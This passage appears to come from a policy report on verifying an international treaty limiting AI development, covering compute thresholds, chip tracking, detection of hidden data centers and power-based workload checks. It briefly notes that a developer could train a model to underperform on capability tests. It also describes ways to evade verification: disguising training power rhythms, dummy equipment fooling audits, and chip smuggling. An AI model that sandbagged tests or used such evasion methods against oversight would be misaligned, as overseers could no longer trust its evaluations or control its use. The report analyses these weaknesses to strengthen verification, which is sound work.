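| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 200 days |
| 6.3-fold | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP | 45 days |
| 10-fold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 12 hours |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the threshold for the ban would have to fall within two years to the level where monitoring now begins. Lowering the threshold would be easy, but enforcing the lower one would require finding clusters much smaller than 16 H100s.

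These rates describe progress when research is mostly legal. The treaty draft would restrict that research, which should slow progress if the restrictions work. A cap on the size of training runs might also slow progress, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains depend on scale. Over ten years, better algorithms may have made very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply a 2.23-fold yearly improvement at 10²³ FLOP, but it warns that this figure extrapolates from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller.

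Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery during an agreement could make the limits far too loose before anyone had evidence of a trend.

Inference weakens a training limit in another way. Current reasoning models give better answers if they can work on a problem for longer, so a user can partly make up for a smaller training run by using more compute afterward. *Beyond Training* found that every existing legal regime with a compute threshold bases it on training and that none attaches an obligation to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. A limit based on that sum would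 track capability better but be harder to enforce. Users decide how much inference compute to use long after the developer has finished training, so a monitor would have to track how much each of them used on a single problem.

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A rule that counts only the small model's training misses most of the compute behind its abilities. A stricter rule could add the larger model's compute to the total, but a monitor would then have to trace where the training text came from. Because much text on the internet now comes from AI models, the stricter rule could wrongly forbid a modest model whose developer had merely collected web pages.

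### Capability tests

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so testing the model directly seems natural. A program can give it thousands of tasks and calculate a score, and an agreement could forbid any model that scores too high in an area such as AI research.

The main problem is that nobody can test a model until it has been at least partly trained. The treaty draft lets the technical body request saved copies during approved runs and pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. This helps only with developers who declare their runs. If a secret project finishes a dangerous model, a test can confirm the danger but can't undo the training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training normally leaves copies of a model on many chips, and the parameters of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, so the owner could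 easily hide a copy.

Tests also make errors in both directions. A dangerous model may pass because the test leaves out the ability that matters, or because nobody has yet found the right way to prompt it. Its developer could even train it to do badly on the test. A model tuned to do well on public tests may score high enough to be prohibited even though it is mediocre at real work.

Barnett offers a broader definition based on capability. A model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. This sensibly describes what governments would want to prevent, but it is unworkable as a test because the examiner would have to foresee every modification anyone might make. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own,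 and therefore recommends conservative limits well before that point.

The treaty draft uses capability tests more realistically. The technical body would test models from approved runs to see how much capability developers can now get from a given amount of compute, then use the results to adjust the limits. A misleading test could still do harm, but no single score would determine whether a model was legal.

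### Models that already exist

A ban on new training does not settle what to do with finished models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone could download many of them. The treaty draft would let people keep using existing models but limit further training to 10²³ FLOP. This would give developers an incentive to finish very large models before the agreement took effect.

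The authors thought this was acceptable in August 2025, when existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Much more capable models exist now, including some that the leading companies haven't released. The draft requires owners to register their chips but has no separate inventory of finished models. Unless the agreement added one, governments might not know which unreleased models their rivals were already using.

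If any existing model is catastrophically dangerous on Barnett's definition, a limit on training comes too late for it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a dangerous one would very likely run on a cluster too small to register. Barnett thinks governments would then have to monitor even small clusters, either to look for prohibited uses or to verify that the chips run only approved models. An agreement signed today would have to use the same imperfect capability tests to sort existing models into those anyone may run and those that need controls.

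### Approved techniques and restricted research

The treaty draft also regulates how developers train. The technical body would keep a list of approved AI techniques, and any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only those. Before starting such a run, the developer would have to submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors would check the code against the list before approving the run. The technical body could approve small changes in advance, so that engineers wouldn't need permission for every adjustment.

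The whitelist is a safety rule that also helps detect forbidden research. A training run that uses an unlisted technique suggests that somebody has been doing such research, even if the run itself is small enough to be legal.

A program could compare code with a list of known techniques fairly well. It would have more trouble determining whether unfamiliar code was a new technique or a tidier version of an old one. If it rejected everything unfamiliar, it would block harmless improvements. If it matched code to known techniques too loosely, a developer could hide a real advance inside an approved category.

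Data is a particular weakness of the draft's definition of training methods. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. The definition includes selecting and generating data, but a developer could use an approved selection method on much better data. The definition also leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, so a new way of using an existing model wouldn't need approval.

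Below 10²² FLOP, the whitelist doesn't apply, so the draft relies on its ban on restricted research. That category includes training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. These phrases give researchers a general idea of what is banned, but don't make clear whether a particular experiment is. The exemption for specific applications is also unclear in some cases, since a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one. The drafters have acknowledged that they don't yet have a specific, workable definition of restricted research. Without one, a machine could flag suspicious projects for people to examine but couldn't decide which were illegal.

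### Fixed rules, broad standards and who may change them

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a rule, while a ban on research that "would materially advance toward" superintelligence is a standard. A machine can apply a rule consistently and with little effort, and rival governments can check the result independently. A standard can cover workarounds that its drafters didn't foresee, but two honest inspectors may disagree about what it requires.

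*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses AI researcher Sara Hooker's argument that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. *Beyond Training* cites an opposite complaint from a critic named Carey that the AI Act's "systemic risk" standard makes uncertainty permanent and leaves private companies to define important risks.

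A capable language model could apply a standard to far more cases than a committee could, but developers could keep rewriting a proposal until the model approved it. The United States and China would also have to agree on which model to use, and each would suspect the other of having influenced the model's training.

A monitor that people have to trust would probably work best if machines applied the fixed rules and reported apparent violations of the standards to people. The fixed rules would still need frequent updates, so it matters a great deal who can change them.

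In the treaty draft, either the United States or China can block a change to the limits. Other member states can recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them. The director-general's thirty-day emergency power covers the compute limits, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. The council must hold a review conference every three years. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a thousandfold between conferences.

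These arrangements protect both powers from having new restrictions forced on them. But whenever the two disagree, the old limit stays in force and permits more each month. An agreement could reverse this by lowering the limits automatically every year unless both powers voted to stop. The negotiators would have to choose a rate. If they chose tenfold a year and progress was really threefold, the limit after two years would be about eleven times stricter than necessary and would outlaw a good deal of harmless work.

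## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centers

Once an authority has set its limits, it has to find the computers they apply to. It can track AI chips from the factory and register where each one ends up, or search for buildings that might house them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more promising, because hidden data centers may be hard to spot and distributed training increasingly lets many small sites do the work of a large one. But some searching is unavoidable, since millions of chips left the factory before anyone kept a register.

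### Following new chips from the factory

Only a few companies can make the parts of a leading AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML builds all of the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC makes most of the processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how a tracking system could use these bottlenecks. Inspectors would record every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking machines leave the system, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, since in the worst case governments could stop all production of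 new chips.

A factory might understate its output, but inspectors could check its reports against its suppliers' records. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts chip sales into the amounts of memory, packaging and silicon wafers the chips must have used, then compares those amounts with world supply. Inspectors could do the same for a single factory. If it had received enough memory for 100,000 chips but reported making 80,000, they would ask it to account for the remaining memory.

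The authority also has to know that a chip stays where its owner installed it. Scher and Thiergart's low-tech method is to send inspectors to count the chips and put up security cameras, which could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. In their high-tech method, the chip proves its location by answering timed messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometers from the server. The chip signs its answers with a secret key. An owner who extracted the key could put it in a decoy device at the declared site and move the real chip elsewhere. The method therefore needs tamper-resistant hardware, either in new chips or in a second processor added to old ones.

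Tracking would also have to include China's own chip industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production of AI compute at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, but that is still a lot of hardware, and tracking it would require inspectors inside Chinese factories. A completely secret factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think plants for frontier chips are too large and complex to build covertly. If dangerous models come to need far less compute, simpler chips might be enough, but a secret factory would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

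### Chips that companies have already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total.

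These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies the same 20 million. An inspector counting physical chips would get a different number, because some chips are several times as fast as an H100 and others are slower.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips mostly from financial data rather than serial numbers. According to its *Methodology* for the ownership estimates, its researchers start from chipmakers' revenue and divide it among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and spending figures. For example, they assign Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. An inspector could use this to judge whether Microsoft had declared roughly the right number of chips, but not to locate them.

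Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so these five companies could fill most of a first register from their own inventories. The rest would take longer to register because its owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own clusters, national laboratories and government-supported projects.

The figure of 15 percent for located chips dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and is out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that by December 3, 2026, the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage roughly tripled in about a year, even though the total stock of chips was growing fast, so open sources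 can find well over 15 percent.

Coverage is much thinner in China. When the database held 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources. For similar reasons, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures it takes from Epoch AI as lower bounds.

Smuggling also makes AI chips harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls. That would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The figure combines two estimates of the same flow. One uses indictments and news investigations to estimate how many chips left legal supply chains, with a median of 530,000. The other uses the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market and the size of their deals, with a median of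 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

Some of the evidence came from the kind of checks a monitoring authority would use:

- **Counting equipment on site.** Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia cataloged equipment at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to only about 86,000.
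- **Comparing trade records.** China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Audits can also fail. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they allegedly diverted servers to China by faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who counts racks without testing what is inside them could be fooled by dummy equipment.

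An agreement signed now would start with many existing chips that nobody can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving on the order of a million. That is enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If new chips were tracked better, another year of such growth would reduce a million untracked chips from 5 percent of the stock to less than 2 percent. But those million chips would still be untracked, and the number a secret project needs doesn't depend on the size of the stock.

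### What a physical search can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how power use and heat become less distinctive in smaller data centers. The last column of the table shows how long each cluster, running at 40 percent utilization, would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty draft's ban on training begins.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Ordinary customers with similar power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
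|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Large cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospital and university campuses | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | 29 days |
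| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | 10 months |

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could therefore break the ban in a month while looking like part of a hotel from above. The clusters in the table will also get physically smaller as chips improve. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, runs the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s on 946 MW, according to Epoch AI. At that efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 8.5 MW.

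#### Satellite and aerial images

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It uses the number and diameter of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit stated. Where another estimate was available, Epoch AI's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it.

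Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment works only if the analyst identifies the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Below about 10 MW, cooling equipment stops distinguishing a data center from other buildings. Large ground-mounted cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to about 18,000 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building with an array of them stands out. At 1 MW, vendors' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead. At 100 kW, the facility fits in a 12-meter container and is cooled by the kind of packaged unit found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

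The best test of satellite detection so far used a classifier, published in 2025 by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A note in the data describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

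The result fits the analysis of cooling equipment, but four sites are too few to show at what size the classifier starts to fail. None of them lay between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They give no false-alarm rate for the classifier, so readers can't tell how useful it would be for searching a whole country.

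Size doesn't guarantee detection either. Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as each rack of chips gives off more heat. It also warns that it probably misses many sites below 100 MW, mostly because nobody has reported on them.

Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimeters across and view a building from the side. But they show only the outside of the building, and a government can close its airspace to them, while satellites need no permission to pass overhead.

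#### Thermal images

A thermal image can show whether the cooling equipment visible in an ordinary photograph is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image that the satellite company SatVu took of a bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The image showed heat from cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. An AI data center would give off heat from the same kinds of equipment, so a thermal image can reveal a busy computing site but not what it computes.

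Thermal imaging is probably most useful for checking a place that analysts already suspect. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described an experiment in which analysts combined thermal and ordinary satellite images and concluded that a dormant North Korean nuclear reactor was probably running again. Those analysts knew where the reactor was, but someone searching for an unknown 1 MW cluster would have to distinguish its heat from that of every hospital and cold-storage warehouse in the area.

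#### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. A data center's demand is high and nearly constant, so analysts with access to utility records can look for that pattern.

Inspectors searching power records for undeclared data centers would find many innocent sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Inspectors can use power records to decide which large sites to ask about, but the records can't show that a site is doing AI work, and at 100 kW there are millions of possible customers.

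The utility also has to cooperate, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records. Generating power on site is one of several ways to hide a project, and deliberate hiding lowers the chance of detection for projects of every size.

#### Network traffic and ground sensors

A training run moves enormous amounts of data between chips, but if the chips are all in one data center, that traffic stays on the internal network. Outsiders might notice occasional downloads of data or software, but these look much like any other company's traffic.

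Sensors on the ground can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibrations from fans and compressors. They have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. They are most useful for underground facilities, which cameras can't see.

#### Documents and people

A data center needs generators, transformers, cooling equipment and permits, as well as chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private records to find undeclared sites. In the United States, an air-quality permit for backup generators often gives the number of generators and the power of each. The full application may include the owner's name and blueprints. Other countries publish less, and local rules vary within the United States.

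A technician who installed the chips in a disguised data center knows what they are and can report them. But smaller sites employ fewer people who might do so. Suppose each worker at a secret site has a 2 percent chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 64 percent with 50 workers and 10 percent with five.

Splitting a large project into many small sites can bring the chance of detection back up because, as MIRI points out, technicians would have to visit each site for setup and maintenance. This doesn't apply to a project that fits in a single small site.

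Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is the part of hardware control most likely to fail first. The size of a cluster barely affects how hard it is to track new chips or monitor chips in a known building, but smaller unknown clusters are harder to find.

### Why most alarms would be false

Illicit data centers are very rare, so even an accurate test for them will mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose 5 of 20,000 candidate sites are illicit, and a test flags 90 percent of illicit sites and 1 percent of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 illicit sites and about 200 innocent ones, so only about 2 percent of its alarms will be correct.

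A second test with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would keep about 4 illicit sites and 2 innocent ones from the 204 or so flagged, raising the share of correct alarms to about 67 percent. Requiring both tests to agree also causes more misses, lowering the chance of flagging all five illicit sites from 59 percent to 35 percent.

Whether 2 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If inspectors can visit freely, 204 visits is far better than 20,000. But governments have proposed far fewer inspections in the past. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. At seven a year, inspectors would take 29 years to check 204 alarms, but less than a year to check the six that survive a second independent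 test.

Satellite images and power records are only partly independent ways to find data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten call them independent because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power, and vice versa. But in their own analysis, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets resemble a 1 MW data center both from above and in their electricity use. A hospital mistaken for a data center by one method is therefore more likely than an average building to be mistaken for one by the other.

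This can cancel most of the benefit of a second test. If the second test wrongly confirmed one in ten of the innocent sites flagged by the first, instead of one in a hundred, 20 false alarms would remain and about 17 percent of alarms would be correct. If it confirmed half of them, 4 percent would be correct, barely better than with one test. Both tests can also miss the same site, because a cluster with very efficient chips needs less cooling and less power.

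A second test is better if its evidence comes from a different source than the first. A supermarket can resemble a data center because it has chillers and a steady demand for power, but it has no reason to buy 1,000 GPUs. Sales records or a tip from an employee would clear it when another photograph of its roof wouldn't.

The search may also be harder than the example suggests. Its figure of 20,000 candidates falls within the estimated range of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kW, but that estimate covers only buildings that people already call data centers, and an illicit cluster might be in a warehouse or an office block. With a million candidates and the same five illicit sites, one test would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Two fully independent tests would still leave 100 false alarms, and only 4 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

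### What AI can add to the search

AI would help mainly by combining many clues that mean little separately. In the example with 20,000 candidates, the odds that a given site is illicit start at about 1 to 4,000. Each independent clue multiplies those odds by how much more often it occurs at illicit sites than at innocent ones. The test in the example multiplies them by 90. A weak clue that is three times as common at illicit sites only triples the odds, but eight such clues multiply the starting odds by 6,561, making the site 62 percent likely to be illicit.

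The clues could include a new substation, more generators than the business seems to need, heat from an empty-looking building at night, or a delivery from a company that also supplies data centers. A human analyst could investigate these at a few sites, while software could look for all of them at 20,000 sites every week. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search permit databases and find the addresses of data centers it has only heard about.

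The eight clues have to be independent, as the two tests did. A cold store can have a large chiller, a warm roof and a high electricity bill, so a program that counted these as three separate clues would overstate the evidence that the building is a data center. The program would need data on ordinary buildings to learn which clues tend to occur together.

Good training examples are also scarce. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who develop AI to analyze satellite images for nuclear safeguards, have plenty of images but find them extremely hard to label. One image may cover an area 16 kilometers across, in which a car takes up only a pixel or two. A program for finding illicit data centers would have to learn mostly from known ones, whose owners usually had no reason to disguise them. It might detect those very well and still miss a site built to look like something else.

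More capable AI could detect smaller undeclared data centers, since it might notice differences between illicit and innocent sites that people and current programs overlook. But clues that are equally common at both kinds of site don't help tell them apart, no matter how many there are. A container with 100 H100-equivalents and an ordinary air conditioner may give off nothing else that a satellite or an electricity meter can record. To find it, the authority would need a record of who bought the chips, a witness who had seen them, or an inspector with a reason to look inside.

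## Checking what declared computers are being used for

A register of chips and sites doesn't show what the chips are used for. The same cluster can run a permitted chatbot or a forbidden training run. An owner could prove its compliance by handing over its models, code and customers' conversations, but no leading company would show those to a rival state. Chip-use verification is meant to confirm that declared chips run only permitted workloads while revealing as little else as possible.

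*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the checking of declared clusters into three questions: whether the owner described its jobs truthfully, whether those jobs are legal, and whether the cluster also ran jobs that the owner left out. Verifiers can answer the first two from records of honest work, but those records can't rule out a job that nobody recorded.

### From switching chips off to building checks into them

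The most reliable method is to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose this wherever inspectors can't establish what the hardware is running, with continued checks that it stays off. Because all the chips at a declared site share a power supply, the authority could shut down the whole site from one point if doubts remained. A shutdown would also stop all the legal work there, so governments will want something less drastic.

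| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Control of the site's power and continued checks | That the chips are running nothing | Ready |
| Inspectors on site | The host's consent and trained staff | What hardware is there and how it is connected | Ready |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff who are willing to talk | Whatever the staff know | Ready, but of uncertain value |
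| Power sensors | Tamper-proof meters on the supply cables | Whether power use fits the declared work | Small experiments and simulations |
| Network taps and re-running | A guarded site, taps on every outside link and a sealed place to repeat jobs | Whether sampled jobs match the owner's account | Designs and early hardware tests |
| Mechanisms in the chips | New or modified chips that both sides trust | Potentially everything the chips do | Years away for the strongest versions |

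Mechanisms inside the chips could give the most detailed evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the counters are meant for debugging and that firmware can access them. Many recent chips also offer confidential computing, which runs a program where the chip's owner can't read or alter it and then signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic to test a model confidentially. Confidential computing is not yet ready to verify a whole frontier training run by a hostile state.

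Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant operation counter, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Older chips would remain a problem in the meantime. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that location checks and expiring licenses can be added to existing chips only if those chips already have suitable firmware. Some simpler checks could come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, considering only methods that could be in place in about a year.

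Rival states would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer because, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can check the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The paper describes devices outside the chip as more promising, and says engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. It classes rules on data center computing as unverifiable today and estimates that verification is a few years away, which presumably allows time to secure a complete system and install it everywhere.

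### What power measurements can rule out

A power meter on a supply cable doesn't depend on the owner's chips or software, and every operation uses energy. Power is roughly the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus overhead such as cooling. But the energy per operation varies, and the operator controls much of what determines it, so the same reading can be consistent with very different amounts of computation.

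Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. They assumed a perfect meter and inspectors who could confirm the numerical precision of the declared work. In the worst case, the hidden work that the meter couldn't rule out was between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The lower figure comes from a demonstration on a real chip, and the upper from a calculation that resolves every uncertainty in the cheater's favor. The result can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

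Extra information lowers the upper figure to 0.059, but only if several demanding conditions all hold. For instance, inspectors would have to repeat the declared work on their own hardware and know the monitored chips' clock speed, which they cannot yet measure reliably. The paper gives no figure for whole facilities, but if 0.059 applied to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the meter could not rule out a hidden 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty draft's limit for a training run, every two days.

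Power measurements look more useful for recognizing what kind of work is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A companion study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), simulated a facility with a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Its detector recognized at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The study also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one defeated the detector in short observations, and over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs disguised that way. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

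The data center in that study was simulated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different method on a real Nvidia H200. The detector learned the electrical pattern of the chip's declared work and flagged any departure from it. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The test used one chip and a very small model, so the false alarm rate at a real data center could be quite different.

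An alarm from this detector means only that the work is undeclared, so ordinary scientific computing would also set it off if the owner hadn't declared it. The detector also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson included training in those recordings, the detector could miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with training they arrange themselves.

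### Cankaya's design: record everything and check a sample

After a suspicious power reading, inspectors still need to find out what the chips were running. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a way to do this without showing them the owner's secrets. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. He assumes two hostile states with the world's best hackers, each working with its own companies. He wants the system to work with existing AI chips and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

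The design would handle an ordinary chatbot request as follows:

1. **Seal the cluster.** Guards, cameras and sensors ensure that data can enter and leave only through known cables.
2. **Record the traffic.** A network tap on each cable copies everything that passes, including the user's request and the chatbot's reply.
3. **Commit to the record.** The tap computes a cryptographic hash of each batch of data. This is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backward from it to the data. The inspecting side receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data and an index of what it claims each batch contains.
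4. **Pick samples.** Later, the inspecting side chooses some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them. A harmless substitute wouldn't match the hash.
5. **Repeat the job.** The data goes into a sealed environment inside the owner's facility, with at least three small computer clusters. The owner trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster repeats the job using the model and settings that the owner declared, and checks that the output is the same.
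6. **Release a finding.** The clusters also check the job against the rules. If they agree with each other, they release a result in a format that both sides have accepted in advance. For a violation, this could be just the hashes of the suspicious data.

An owner that can't produce the right data has failed the check. If the repeated job gives a different output, or the three clusters disagree, an investigation is required, because the cause may be a technical fault.

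The two sides don't have to trust each other's chips. They only have to trust simple parts such as optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fiber that send the same light signal to two places. An inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope. The splitters let the computers' owner see everything the inspecting side receives and confirm that it contains no secrets.

*Verification for International AI Governance* has a similar plan but would put the sealed computers in a neutral data center that the rival states build and guard together. Cankaya would rather confidential data not leave the owner's facility, even encrypted. That requires securing a sealed environment at every site, and Cankaya acknowledges that more sealed environments would mean more places where secrets could leak.

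*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification: network taps, security features in chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once it is fully developed, so a state that fooled the taps could still be exposed by the power meters or by an employee. For now, according to the paper, a state could probably get around the layers that rely on chips, taps or sensors. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully.

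The taps in Cankaya's design make it hard to get the results of a forbidden job out of the cluster, though they don't prevent the job from running. If somebody secretly trained a model inside the cluster, its parameters or answers would have to pass through a tapped cable, and the owner would have no declared job to explain them. Somebody could still carry the model out on a disk, which is one reason the site needs guards. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues worked out a detailed design for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

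The design is better suited to inference than to training. Training moves far more data between chips, so the authority would need either a much larger sealed area or very fast taps inside the cluster. Repeating a job exactly is also difficult. One reader of the LessWrong version of Cankaya's paper objected that all the software would have to behave identically every time, which would slow honest work and drive serious projects to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

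This limitation matters less at sites permitted only to run inference, because any training there is a violation and inspectors don't need to repeat it to know that. It matters much more at sites where some training is legal and an owner could describe a forbidden run as a permitted one.

### How many samples inspectors need

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records come from illicit jobs and inspectors check *n* records at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − *f* of being innocent, so the probability that all of them are innocent is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one illicit job is therefore:

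1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of the records are illicit, 3,000 samples give about a 95 percent chance of catching one.

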